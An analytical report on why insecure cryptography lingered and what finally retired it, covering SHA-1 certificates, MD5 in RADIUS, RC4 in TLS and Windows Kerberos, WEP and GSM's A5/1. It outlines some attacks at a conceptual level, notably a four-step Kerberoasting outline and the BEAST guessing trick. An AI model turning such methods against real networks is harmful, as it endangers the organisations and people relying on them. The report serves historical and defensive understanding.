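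As early as March 2006, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010. Few agencies did. Route Fifty's *Why so slow to move off SHA-1?* (2014) recounts that in 2011 NIST set a new limit, banning SHA-1 for new signatures after 31 December 2013. In January 2014, NIST installed a SHA-1 certificate on one of its own websites. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) found that in February 2014, nine years after the first theoretical attacks were published, more than 98% of all certificates on the web still used SHA-1.

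The browser makers phased out SHA-1 certificates, which NIST had not managed to do. Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would stop accepting them in 2017. Google announced a schedule of warnings in Chrome in September 2014, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, followed later that month. All three agreed that nobody should issue SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 or trust them after 1 January 2017, according to DigiCert's *Mozilla to Add SHA-1 Security Warnings* (2014).

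These deadlines influenced decisions long before they arrived, because certificates last for years. A four-year SHA-1 certificate sold in 2014 would stop working before it expired. Netcraft's *SHA-2 very cryptographic so secure such growth wow* attributes the long-term shift to this. Chrome made the pressure visible. By October 2015, it crossed out the "https" in the address of any site whose SHA-1 certificate expired in 2017 or later, making the site look worse than one with no encryption.

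A bug unrelated to hash functions also moved many sites to SHA-2. Heartbleed, a programming error disclosed in 2014, forced the owners of about half a million certificates to replace them, and many authorities were by then issuing SHA-2 certificates. SHA-2 overtook SHA-1 in May 2015, according to Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using "insecure" SHA-1 algorithm* (2015).

Research could still help defend a deadline once one was set, as it did later that year. Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business, proposed to the industry's rule-making body, the CA/Browser Forum, that authorities be allowed to issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016. It had "a very small number of very large enterprise customers" who couldn't switch in time. A team that included Stevens and Pierre Karpman then published an estimate that renting enough machines for a full collision would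 cost $75,000 to $120,000, about a tenth of earlier estimates. Symantec and its supporters withdrew the proposal on 12 October 2015.

The team had supported that estimate by finding a collision in SHA-1's inner function, starting from a value they chose. *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks* (Karpman, 2017) reports that this took 64 graphics processors less than two weeks. Nobody could forge anything with the collision. Still, this partial result and its cost estimate were enough to keep an existing deadline in place, whereas the stronger-sounding result of 2005 had not led to one.

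Some certificate authorities tried to evade the rules. WoSign, a Chinese company, backdated certificates to make them appear to predate the ban, and Mozilla, Apple and Google stopped trusting its new certificates, according to PKI Consortium's *2017* (2017). Losing that trust nearly puts an authority out of business, because customers won't buy certificates that browsers reject. NIST had no comparable penalty for an agency that ignored its advice.

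Browser makers still had to proceed carefully, because some companies run equipment that decrypts their employees' web traffic and presents its own certificate to the browser. If that certificate relies on SHA-1, a browser that rejects SHA-1 may reject every secure site. This caused trouble in January 2016, according to Mozilla's planning page *SHA-1*. Mozilla therefore ran an experiment in December 2016 to measure how common the problem was, then switched SHA-1 off for a growing share of its users.

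### How much of the move preceded the collision

On 23 February 2017, researchers from CWI, a Dutch research institute, and Google published two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Chrome 56, which distrusted all SHA-1 certificates from public authorities, had been scheduled for release about a month earlier, according to InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* (2016). Firefox completed its own switch away from SHA-1 certificates on 24 February, under a plan from the previous autumn.

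| Date | What the survey counted | Share using SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | All web certificates (Netcraft) | over 98% |
| May 2015 | All web certificates (Netcraft) | about half |
| May 2016 | Use in Firefox (Mozilla) | 3.5% |
| October 2016 | Use in Firefox (Mozilla) | 0.8% |
| January 2017 | 13 million certificates (Netcraft) | 1.0% |
| 23 February 2017 | Web traffic (Mozilla) | well under 0.1% |

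The Firefox figures for 2016 come from Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016), and the last row from Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017). On Netcraft's counts alone, SHA-1 lost 97 of its 98 percentage points in the three years before the collision was demonstrated.

A survey by Venafi, a company that sells certificate management, found much wider use of SHA-1: 35% of websites in November 2016 and 21% in March 2017, according to The Register's *Time's up for SHA-1 hash algo, but one in five websites* (2017). These figures are probably higher because Venafi's *21% of websites still use SHA-1* covers 33 million sites visible at public internet addresses, which may include routers, printers and forgotten test servers. Many such devices sign their own certificates, so certificate authorities and browser deadlines have little influence over them. Kudelski Security's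 *A perspective on the state of the SSLiverse as of early 2016* (2016) found that about 77% of self-signed certificates used SHA-1 and another 12% used MD5.

Even by Venafi's count, 65% of sites were not using SHA-1 three months before the collision. The share still using it fell another 14 points by March, which could be due to the collision, the browsers' cut-off or both. The collision came too late to have caused the replacement on the sites people actually visited.

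*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) attributes the industry's reluctance to replace SHA-1 largely to the fact that a collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. That is plausible for the years up to 2013, but it doesn't explain why the browser makers then set a deadline while a collision still seemed impractical. One possible answer is that attacks on MD5 had made the danger believable, and so helped to retire SHA-1. When Mozilla announced its schedule in 2014, it mentioned that attackers had used MD5 collisions to obtain fraudulent certificates. Microsoft had moved first, the year after Flame was discovered posing as Microsoft software. The link is only an inference from the order of events, though, and Microsoft might have acted on NIST's advice even without the attacks on MD5.

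### The attack of 2020 and where both functions remain

The 2017 collision was the weaker kind, in which both files begin the same way. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 that took roughly as much computation. They used it to make two keys for the email encryption program PGP with different owners' names, so that a signature on one key was also valid for the other. The same kind of attack had produced the forged certificate authority in 2008, but browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017.

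It did matter for the uses that the browsers' deadlines had not touched. NIST still allowed SHA-1 where a collision alone does no obvious harm, such as checking a message with a secret key that the attacker doesn't know. The 2030 deadline covers all of these uses, and when NIST announced it in December 2022, it cited Leurent and Peyrin's paper as evidence that attacks had become more severe. Before the deadline, NIST plans to publish a new version of the hash standard without SHA-1. The deadline falls 25 years after the first theoretical attack and almost 14 years after the first collision.

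The version-tracking system Git still depends heavily on SHA-1. A few months after the 2017 collision, its developers adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects and rejects files made with the known attacks, which removed most of the urgency to replace it. In 2020 they added SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, as an option, and they later announced that Git 3.0 would make it the default for new projects. The change has been slow mainly because a copy of a project that uses one function can't simply exchange its history with a copy that uses the other.

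MD5 is still used for tasks that people don't think of as security, though they should think of at least one of them that way. Kocher pointed out in 2009 that many programs keep databases of MD5 values to check whether files have changed. The organisers of the Berlin congress themselves published MD5 hashes so that people could check their downloads of the talk.

The more serious case is RADIUS, a protocol from the 1990s that companies and internet providers use to decide who may log in to a network. A network device asks a central server whether to admit a user, and the server's answer includes a check value computed with MD5. In July 2024 a team that included Stevens and Dan Shumow, one of the two Microsoft researchers who had warned about Dual_EC_DRBG, showed that an attacker positioned between the device and the server could turn a refusal into an acceptance. They computed the collision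 in a few minutes. Wang's first collisions were twenty years old by then, but engineers had assumed that RADIUS was safe because its designers had included a secret shared by the device and the server in the MD5 computation.

Vendors released updates that require an additional check on each message, which also uses MD5, but in a keyed form for which nobody has published a practical attack. The lasting remedy is to send RADIUS traffic inside modern encryption, but old network equipment often doesn't support this.

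## Changing defaults in software: web and Windows encryption

Browser makers could retire SHA-1 certificates by setting a date and keeping to it. They have less control over the ciphers that encrypt web traffic, because the browser and server negotiate one for each connection. The history of the RC4 cipher shows how much replacement depends on who controls the default. Researchers attacked its use on the web in 2013, and all the major browsers had dropped it by the end of 2016. RC4 also makes a password-guessing attack on Windows networks much easier. That attack became known in 2014, but Microsoft did not change the default until April 2026.

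### How browser and server agree on a cipher

Web encryption uses the Transport Layer Security (TLS) standard, whose earliest versions were called SSL. A client, such as a browser, opens a connection by telling the server the newest version it supports and which ciphers it accepts, and the server picks one of those ciphers. A cipher's use can therefore mean how many clients offer it, how many servers accept it, or how often servers pick it. A cipher can disappear from nearly all traffic while most clients still offer it.

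An attacker between two modern machines, for example on a café's wireless network, could exploit this leftover support. When a server didn't answer a modern request, browsers used to assume it was old and try again with an older version of the protocol. An attacker could block the first attempts until the browser asked for SSL 3, which dates from 1996. Other attacks changed the browser's list of ciphers on its way to the server.

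Either side can end this danger by removing the old option, but it can then no longer connect to partners that support nothing better. Browser makers kept the weak cipher because they worried that users who got an error message would switch to a browser that still opened the site. Website owners kept it because they worried about shutting out visitors with old phones.

### Six years of connections

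In *Coming of Age*, Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018) examined how use of the weak options changed as researchers published attacks on them. They used records of 319.3 billion connections, collected from February 2012 to March 2018 at several universities and research networks, mainly in North America. The opening messages of these connections were unencrypted, so they could see what clients offered and what servers chose without reading anyone's data. To study servers, they also used internet-wide scans from August 2015 to May 2018. They built a database of 1,684 "fingerprints", the characteristic lists of options that particular programs send, and used it to identify the software behind about 69% of the connections that were recorded in enough detail to compare.

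| Attack | Weak option | Connections using it | Clients offering or servers accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC4 attacks, from 2013 | RC4 | 60% (August 2013), almost none (March 2018) | Popular sites accepting: 92.8% (October 2013), 19.1% (2018) |
| POODLE, 2014 | SSL 3 | Few since mid-2014, under 0.01% (February 2018) | Servers accepting: over 45% (September 2015), under 25% (May 2018) |
| FREAK and Logjam, 2015 | Export ciphers | 677 connections in 2018 | Clients offering: 28% (2012), 1% (2018) |
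| Sweet32, 2016 | Triple DES | 1.4% (mid-2012), 0.3% (2018) | Clients offering: nearly all (late 2016), over 69% (2018) |

The client figures are shares of connections, so a popular browser counts for far more than an obscure program. University users may also have newer machines than a hospital or a factory. The scans began too late to provide a baseline for the attacks of 2013 and 2014. The study can only compare the dates of attacks and declines, and researchers published attacks so often during the period studied that a decline usually followed several of them.

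### BEAST, and the advice to use RC4

In September 2011 researchers presented BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0, which more than 90% of connections still used in 2012. BEAST exploited the way TLS 1.0 used block ciphers such as AES in their usual mode, CBC. In this mode, the sender combines each block of text with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, so that identical blocks encrypt differently. TLS 1.0 continued this chain from one message to the next, so an eavesdropper knew in advance what value the browser would combine with the next block.

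That let the attacker test guesses. Suppose the browser combined a secret block with the value A, and the attacker knows that it will combine the next block with B. To test the guess G, the attacker gets the browser to send G ⊕ A ⊕ B, where ⊕ means combining bit by bit so that using the same value twice cancels it out. The browser combines this with B, which leaves G ⊕ A. If the guess is right, the cipher receives the same input as before, and the two encrypted blocks match.

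TLS 1.1 had removed this flaw in 2006, but few browsers or servers supported it. RC4 combines the text with a stream of random-looking bytes instead of encrypting it in blocks. Experts therefore encouraged server operators to choose RC4 whenever a client offered TLS 1.0 or older.

In March 2013 other researchers published an attack on RC4. Some values appear slightly too often in the stream RC4 generates, so if a browser repeatedly sends the same secret, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, an eavesdropper can work it out statistically. The attack affected operators who had followed the 2011 advice to switch to RC4 because their previous option was broken.

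It isn't clear how many operators followed the advice to switch to RC4. Kotzias and colleagues saw no significant rise in its use after BEAST, but their records begin five months after the attack, so they could have missed an early switch. Browser makers had also worked around BEAST by splitting messages into smaller pieces, which required no change to the servers. Because the real successor was not yet widely deployed, operators got confusing advice, first to move to RC4 and then to move away from it.

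### Why RC4 took years to fall

In August 2013, five months after the first attack on RC4, 60% of connections still used it. Its use then began to decline. The timing fits browsers' adoption of TLS 1.2 at least as well as it fits the attack. TLS 1.2 had existed since August 2008 and offers newer ciphers that are safe from both BEAST and the RC4 attacks, but servers couldn't choose those ciphers until browsers offered them. Chrome supported TLS 1.2 from 20 August 2013, Safari from October, Internet Explorer from November and Firefox from February 2014.

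Kotzias and colleagues credit the attacks on RC4 and on CBC with spurring the adoption of TLS 1.2. If they are right, the attacks got people to use a successor that had been available for five years. But browser makers may have planned the upgrade anyway, and Edward Snowden's leaks, which made encryption a public issue in June 2013, may also have contributed.

Servers moved away from RC4 before clients did. The share of connections using it had been falling for almost 18 months when the share of clients offering it dropped sharply at the beginning of 2015. By then, researchers had strengthened the attacks. That year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, banned RC4 from TLS even as a fallback, according to heise's *Microsoft Sweeps RC4 Remnants from Kerberos*. By the study's dates, Chrome and Microsoft's browsers stopped offering RC4 in May 2015,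 Opera in June, Firefox in January 2016 and Safari that September. Kotzias and colleagues think that the first attack was easy to dismiss as impractical and that browser makers gave up RC4 only when it was clear where the research was heading.

From February 2015, Firefox offered RC4 only after a connection without it had failed, and from May only to sites on a list of exceptions. The list was safer because an attacker can make a connection fail but can't add a site to the list.

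RC4 had almost disappeared from the traffic by 2018 but was still widely supported. About 1.3 million servers, or 3.4% of those scanned, chose RC4 when the scanner offered the ciphers of a 2015 Chrome. One of them belonged to a large Iranian bank and used much stronger ciphers when RC4 was not offered. RC4 was also still included in 39.9% of the distinct client fingerprints.

BEAST and a later timing attack, Lucky 13, both exploited CBC, yet its share of traffic rose slightly and didn't begin to fall until August 2015. *Coming of age* (2018), Kotzias's summary of the study for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, suggests that people lacked better options or were content with the patches. Makers could patch their own products against both attacks, even though the weakness lay in how the standard used CBC, but they had no such patch for RC4. A demonstrated attack seems much less likely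 to lead to a standard's replacement when makers can work around it by themselves.

### SSL 3, export ciphers and Triple DES

POODLE, a 2014 attack on SSL 3, had no workaround. SSL 3 encrypts with either CBC or RC4. POODLE broke its version of CBC, and RC4 was already weak. Publishing the attack had no visible effect on traffic, because SSL 3 was almost out of use by then, though Kotzias and colleagues acknowledge that word of the attack may have spread earlier.

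Users were at risk because their browsers could fall back to SSL 3, however rarely they did so in normal use, so SSL 3's share of traffic is the wrong measure here. Chrome removed the fallback in November 2014, Opera in January 2015, and Firefox in March. Safari dropped SSL 3 altogether in September. POODLE is one of the better examples of a demonstration that changed a default, because the four browsers removed the fallback in under a year after leaving it in place for years.

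Server owners reacted much less. Almost a quarter of servers still accepted SSL 3 in May 2018, although TLS had superseded it in 1999. Modern browsers no longer used it, so owners saw little reason to disable it. Kotzias and colleagues call the figure embarrassingly high and warn that a future attack might use the old code against newer connections. Owners subject to the payment-card industry's security rules did have to act, because those rules banned SSL in June 2016.

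Export ciphers date from the American export controls that also shaped the use of DES. In the 1990s, companies could sell encryption abroad only with deliberately short keys, and programmers left the export ciphers in their software after the government relaxed the rules in the early 2000s. In 2012, clients still offered them in 28% of connections.

In March 2015 the FREAK attack used export ciphers against connections whose two ends both preferred strong encryption. An attacker changed the browser's request to ask for an export cipher, and the server replied with a 512-bit key, which is short enough to break. Some browsers accepted this key although they had never asked for it, a programming error that their makers could patch. Logjam, published in May, didn't depend on such an error. It used a similar weakness in a different method of agreeing on keys, where the server's signature didn't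 cover the choice of cipher, so the browser couldn't tell that someone had altered that choice.

The study found only 677 connections with export ciphers in 2018. This doesn't rule out FREAK or Logjam attacks, because the recording equipment sat near the clients and captured their cipher lists before an attacker could have altered them. The share of clients offering export ciphers had been falling steadily for years, so it's hard to say how much FREAK and Logjam contributed to the decline.

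The Sweet32 attack, published in August 2016, had the least visible effect. Triple DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, so, as with hash collisions, two encrypted blocks are likely to match after about 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes. A match reveals how the two blocks of text differ, so an attacker who knows one can read the other. The attack needs a very long connection. In 2018 every major browser still supported Triple DES, although OpenSSL ran it about ten times slower than AES. Clients offered it in more than 69% of connections, but servers chose it in 0.3%. Kotzias and colleagues find the continued browser support remarkable but perhaps justifiable, since browsers kept Triple DES as a last resort for servers that supported nothing else.

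### Quick to add, slow to drop

Software makers added new ciphers much faster than they removed old ones. In April 2018, four months before TLS 1.3 became an official standard, clients already offered it in 23.6% of connections, up from 0.5% in February. Adding an option carries little risk because a server that doesn't support it will choose another, whereas removing one can leave some users unable to connect.

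Many people also run software that nobody updates. In the study, 1,203 fingerprints stayed the same for more than 1,200 days, and they accounted for almost 22% of the connections it could fingerprint. Google counted 0.3% of Android devices still running version 2.3, which supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0. With more than two billion Android devices in use, that is about six million devices. Many makers of printers and smart light bulbs never send updates.

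For comparison, the share of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, the OpenSSL programming error of 2014, fell very quickly. Kotzias and colleagues cite another team, which estimated that at least 23.7% of servers were vulnerable when the error became public. That team's scans found 5.9% at first and less than 2% within a month, though the estimate and the scans may not cover the same servers. In May 2018 the share was 0.32%. RC4's share of traffic took years to fall that far.

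A server owner could install the corrected OpenSSL without worrying that visitors' browsers would fail to connect. But the speed of the response to Heartbleed can't all be due to its being a software bug rather than a flaw in a standard. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including its secret key, while an attacker exploiting flaws in RC4, POODLE or FREAK first had to get between the victim and the website. Heartbleed also got far more press.

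Server owners also quickly changed how they used the standard, by switching to ways of agreeing on keys that have "forward secrecy". With the older method, anyone who recorded traffic and later obtained the server's secret key could read all of it. Methods with forward secrecy prevent this by using temporary keys. More than 80% of clients supported them in 2012, but most servers didn't choose them. A large shift began right after Snowden's first leaks in June 2013, although nobody had demonstrated a new attack, and by 2018 more than 90% of connections had forward secrecy. Server owners could make the change in their settings, without buying new certificates or excluding anyone, and it usually made connections faster.

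The study's counts end in May 2018, so they can't show how much of this support remains on the web. More recent evidence about RC4 comes from company networks, where Microsoft had kept it available by default.

### RC4 in Windows

Most large organisations manage their accounts and logins with Microsoft's Active Directory. It uses the Kerberos protocol, in which a central server, the domain controller, issues encrypted "tickets" that let users into other services. According to Maruccia, in *Microsoft will soon deprecate the insecure RC4 encryption algorithm*, RC4 was the default cipher for these tickets when Active Directory arrived with Windows 2000. Microsoft added AES in Windows Server 2008, but domain controllers kept issuing RC4 tickets to anyone who asked for them.

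In 2014 the security researcher Tim Medin described an attack that he called Kerberoasting:

1. The attacker takes over any ordinary user's account.
2. From that account the attacker asks for a ticket to a service that runs under a powerful account. Any valid user may do this.
3. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key made from the powerful account's password.
4. The attacker copies the ticket to another computer and tries passwords until one of them decrypts it.

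The attacker guesses passwords on their own machine, so nobody notices and no account gets locked after too many wrong tries. RC4 makes guessing faster because Windows turns a password into an RC4 key in one quick step, while an AES key takes thousands of repeated steps. AES therefore makes the attack much slower but doesn't prevent it. The attack doesn't use the statistical flaws that ended RC4's use on the web.

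According to Medin, attackers can try up to billions of passwords a second. At one billion a second, trying every eight-character password made from the 95 characters on a keyboard takes 77 days. With 14 characters, the length Microsoft recommended, it takes about 150 billion years. But people rarely choose random passwords, and Windows didn't enforce that length for powerful accounts.

Medin had expected the attack to survive for a year or two, until people cleaned up their old passwords and moved to better encryption. In September 2025 he wrote that it still worked "more often than it should", in a passage quoted in a reader comment below *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* (Schneier, 2025). Microsoft knew that RC4 was weak, since it had recommended disabling the cipher for web encryption in 2013.

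### Ascension and the senator's letter

In February 2024 a contractor for Ascension, one of the largest non-profit hospital systems in the United States, clicked a malicious search result on a company laptop. The hackers used Kerberoasting to get from the laptop to powerful accounts on Ascension's Active Directory server. They then stole data on 5.6 million patients and sent thousands of computers ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays. Schneier writes that the breach disrupted care at 140 hospitals, and Bloomberg's *Wyden Says Microsoft Flaws Led to Hack of US Hospital System* (2025) reports that Ascension suspended surgeries.

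The account of how the hackers got in comes from Wyden (2025), a letter by the Democratic senator Ron Wyden that relies on what Ascension told his staff. The letter accuses Microsoft, and Ascension had its own reasons to stress Microsoft's role. But official warnings support the letter's general point. In December 2023, two months before the contractor's click, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the health sector to guard against Kerberoasting and disable RC4.

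Wyden's staff spoke to senior Microsoft officials on 29 July 2024 and asked the company to warn its customers. On 11 October Microsoft published a blog post with advice and announced that it was working on an update to disable RC4. Wyden complained that the post was highly technical and published on an obscure page on a Friday afternoon. Eleven months later Microsoft had still not released the update, and on 10 September 2025 Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to hold the company responsible for "gross cybersecurity negligence" (Reuters, *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'*, 2025).

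On 3 December, twelve weeks after the senator's letter, Microsoft promised in *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) to change the default by mid-2026. Microsoft cited Kerberoasting as a reason but didn't mention Ascension or the senator. It also offered tools to find accounts and devices that still depended on RC4, and invited customers whose equipment couldn't use AES to write in and describe it.

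### The three phases of 2026

| Date | Change to domain controllers |
|---|---|
| 13 January | They log warnings about logins that will fail, and administrators can switch to the new default early |
| 14 April | They use only AES for accounts without an explicit setting, but administrators can go back |
| 14 July | The way back is gone, and RC4 remains only where an administrator has explicitly allowed it |

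The first two dates come from Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026). The January update also labeled the problem CVE-2026-20833. More than eleven years after Medin described the attack, Microsoft was treating its own default as a vulnerability, much as the CVE Program's rules recommend for insecure defaults.

According to Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026), the July update "completes the transition away from RC4-based Kerberos tickets", but customers can keep RC4 for particular services or as the default for a whole network. Keeping it as the default leaves every account on the network open to the attack, and Microsoft logs a warning but allows it. The notice doesn't give the number of networks with such exceptions, so the remaining use of RC4 is unknown.

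Dependence on RC4 is probably still common. In *What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?*, WillAftring (2026), a member of Microsoft's support team, acknowledged in January 2026 that many customers still depended on RC4 "for one reason or another". After the last phase, Ebi Study's *RC4無効化の影響と対処* (2026), a Japanese guide for administrators, described the typical failure, in which people can log in as usual but an old business application, storage device or shared folder stops working.

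Some of these failures are easy to fix. An account whose password hasn't changed for many years may only have an RC4 key, and setting a new password creates AES keys automatically. Failures on devices that don't run Windows are harder to fix. Some of these devices keep their own copy of the keys in a file, and if that file contains only RC4 keys, the device can't read the AES ticket it now receives. The domain controller logs no warning, because it issued the ticket successfully. Microsoft admits that it has limited insight into why such devices fail, and tells customers to test them.

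### What moved Microsoft

The default stayed in place for more than eleven years after Medin's demonstration, though the demonstration may have helped prepare the change. Maruccia reports that Steve Syfuhs, who works on Windows at Microsoft, said after the announcement that developers had been trying to remove RC4 for over a decade. They had fixed its worst problems one by one and then made Windows prefer AES, which greatly reduced the use of RC4 with little disruption. This did little against Kerberoasting, however, because an attacker could still ask for an RC4 ticket.

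Criminal use wasn't enough to change the default either, since CISA was already warning hospitals about the technique before the Ascension breach. That breach differed in the scale of the harm and in the involvement of a senator who made Microsoft's default the issue. Microsoft first promised the update 74 days after his staff called. It still hadn't released the update eleven months later, when he sent a public letter, and it named a date 84 days after that.

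The letter can't have caused this decision, even though it looks like a response to political pressure, because Microsoft had announced it the year before. Some of the preparation was probably also under way well before the letter, since the December announcement includes sample output from the new auditing tools dated 21 January 2025. Most likely, the breach and the staff's questions led to the commitment, and the letter at most sped up the schedule.

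Wyden attributes the long delay to Microsoft's multibillion-dollar business selling extra security services to the customers its defaults expose. Syfuhs attributes it to the difficulty of removing a cipher that had shipped in every version of Windows for 25 years. That explains well why Microsoft kept RC4 available to old devices, but less well why it left RC4 on for everyone else, because the last version of Windows without AES was Windows Server 2003. In 2026 Microsoft switched RC4 off by default and let customers make exceptions for the accounts that needed it. It's hard to see why it couldn't have done this several years earlier, since Firefox had used a list of exceptions for RC4 in 2015.

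## Standards built into equipment: Wi-Fi, mobile networks, transit cards and train brakes

Microsoft could turn off RC4 on most Windows networks with an update. Other standards are built into chips, cards or train radios, which someone has to replace by hand. Even after a convincing break, such a standard can't disappear faster than the equipment that uses it, unless an update reaches at least some of that equipment.

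### A model of renewal

Suppose that devices last L years on average and that owners replace a share 1/L of them each year. Suppose also that every new device uses the successor and that nobody can update the old ones. Owners then replace fewer old devices each year, because fewer are left, and a share of about e^(−t/L) remains after t years.

Ten years is a reasonable value of L for household equipment. Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *When Apps Outlive Vendors* that people expect connected devices to stay in use for roughly a decade. The table compares that case with one in which an update promptly reaches 80% of the devices.

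| Years | Old devices left, no updates | Old devices left, 80% updated at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 12% |
| 10 | 37% | 7% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 1% |

The update lowers the share of old devices but doesn't make it fall any faster afterwards. The share reaches each level 16 years earlier, so it falls to 5% after 14 years instead of 30, and to 1% after 30 years instead of 46.

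The model is crude. If every device lasted exactly ten years, the last old one would be replaced in year ten, and real equipment falls somewhere between that case and the model. The model also assumes that shops stop selling the old kind on day one, which can make a large difference. Wi-Fi 7, the latest generation of home Wi-Fi, is an example, although it is mainly a speed upgrade. The research firm Omdia expects its share of home equipment to rise from 3.6% in 2025 to 13.8% in 2030, according to Computer Weekly. Older generations would then decline as slowly as if routers lasted 45 years, presumably because people keep buying the older kinds.

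Shared equipment makes an old standard even harder to replace. A Wi-Fi router or ticket gate serves many devices, and its owner will hesitate to drop the old standard while even one of them needs it. If 5% of devices need the old standard and each router serves ten devices chosen at random, about 40% of routers will serve at least one that needs it.

### Wi-Fi: a stopgap for existing hardware

The first Wi-Fi standard of 1997 included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). It encrypts each packet with the RC4 cipher, using a key that joins the network's secret key to a 24-bit number, which changes from packet to packet and is sent unencrypted. Only 16.8 million such numbers exist, so they soon repeat, and two packets with the same number use the same stream of random-looking bytes.

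In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a worse flaw. For certain values of the 24-bit number, the first byte of RC4's output is related to a byte of the secret key, so an eavesdropper who collects enough packets can work out the key byte by byte. A second team carried out the attack on a real network within weeks, and free software soon let anyone do it. A longer key hardly helps against this attack, because each extra byte adds little work for the attacker.

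Engineers were already designing a successor based on AES, but most Wi-Fi chips of the time couldn't run AES. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the makers' trade body, therefore took the parts of the design that old chips could handle and released them in 2003 as Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). WPA still used RC4 but mixed a fresh key for every packet, and makers could deliver it as an update to equipment they had already sold. The full successor, WPA2, followed in 2004. The Alliance retired WEP that year, according to SecureW2's *What Is Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP)?*

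TechSpective's *Debunking Wi-Fi Security Myths* (2021) describes the industry's move from WEP to WPA as quick. That's fair for the specification, since WPA was ready as a stopgap about two years after the working attack on WEP. The attack very probably caused the hurry, because WEP was only four years old and the Wi-Fi Alliance didn't wait for the full standard. This is the clearest case so far in this report of a break speeding up the writing of a successor.

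Network owners moved more slowly. In 2008 the security company RSA surveyed business Wi-Fi in New York, Paris and London. According to eWeek's *RSA*, 97% of the 6,096 business access points in New York used some encryption, but WEP was still common. A year earlier, Erik Tews, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Andrei Pyshkin of Darmstadt had published a much faster attack on WEP. Vaas (2007) reported in *The Final Final Nail in WEPs Coffin?* that it needed only 40,000 packets for a 50% chance of finding the key and 85,000 for a 95% chance. An attacker could collect that many in about a minute.

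Shops had a more concrete reason to switch. In January 2007 the American retailer TJX disclosed that intruders had got into its computers, and it later said they had stolen data from at least 45 million payment cards. Canadian privacy investigators reported that the thieves had probably entered through shop Wi-Fi, which TJX was still moving from WEP to WPA. In 2008 the payment-card industry banned new WEP networks in places that handle card data, starting in April 2009, and gave existing ones until 30 June 2010, nine years after the first working attack. The order of events suggests that the theft prompted the ban, though the Darmstadt attack also came in 2007 and could have contributed.

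### How fast WEP disappeared

Every Wi-Fi network broadcasts which encryption it uses, so people can survey networks from the street with an antenna on a car or bicycle. The security firm Sophos sent a cyclist around London in 2012 and found WEP on 19% of 106,874 networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Broken WEP WiFi Encryption Still Operational in Large Numbers*. In Sydney two years later, 4% of 34,476 networks used WEP, according to Stilgherrian, a journalist who attended the presentation. Kaspersky Lab found WEP on 2.7% of 31 million hotspots worldwide in November 2016 (ISPreview, 2016).

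These surveys cover different places, so they don't form a proper time series. Still, all three shares are far below what the model gives for L = 10. At that value, 45% of the original WEP networks would have remained in 2012 and 30% in 2016, counting from WPA2's release in 2004.

One reason is that many owners didn't need new equipment. Routers sold after 2003 generally supported both methods, so owners could switch by changing a setting, and internet providers did it for customers when they sent out new routers. In Leeds, England, WEP was more common on routers from BT than on those from most of its rivals, probably in part because the companies had different upgrade policies.

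The rest of the fall in WEP's share came partly from Wi-Fi's rapid growth, because new networks reduce the old ones' share even if nobody changes the old ones. In the model, if the total number of networks grows by 15% a year, WEP's share falls from 30% to about 6% while the number of WEP networks stays the same. This effect is especially strong in WiGLE, a public database of networks sighted by volunteers, because it keeps networks that have since disappeared. According to *Is WEP still a thing?* (2018), a question-and-answer page, many of WiGLE's WEP entries were at least five years old, and WEP's share fell mainly because volunteers kept adding newer networks.

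WPA3, the latest successor, is spreading slowly. In June 2026 Kaspersky (2026) analysed more than 84,000 free Wi-Fi signals in Mexico City, Guadalajara and Monterrey. Only 2.9% used WPA3, and 17% had weak encryption or none. The company did not separate weak encryption from none, so the 17% doesn't show how much WEP is left. Open networks are easier to attack than WEP networks, and outnumbered them eight to one in the 2016 count.

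### A5/1: a cipher in every old phone

Second-generation mobile networks (GSM, or 2G) encrypt calls between the phone and the mast with A5/1, a cipher from 1987 with a 64-bit key. The industry kept the design secret, but researchers reconstructed it in 1999, and several theoretical attacks followed.

Karsten Nohl, a German security researcher, made the theoretical attack practical. In December 2009 he told a hacker congress in Berlin that volunteers were computing large tables that link stretches of the cipher's output to the internal states that produce them. Phones and masts exchange many routine messages that an eavesdropper can guess. The eavesdropper compares a guess with the encrypted message to recover a stretch of the cipher's output, then uses the tables to find the key. The GSM Association, which represents operators, said this was possible in theory but unlikely in practice. A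 year later Nohl and Sylvain Munaut recorded and decrypted a call on stage using a few cheap phones.

That demonstration directly addressed the Association's objection, and the industry had already specified a stronger successor cipher, A5/3, in 2002. Yet Deutsche Telekom, for example, announced A5/3 for its German 2G network only in December 2013, three years after the demonstration and a few weeks after the German press reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Merkel's phone. The company had tens of thousands of base stations to upgrade, so it must have begun preparing before those reports. The timing could be due to the demonstration, the phone scandal or neither.

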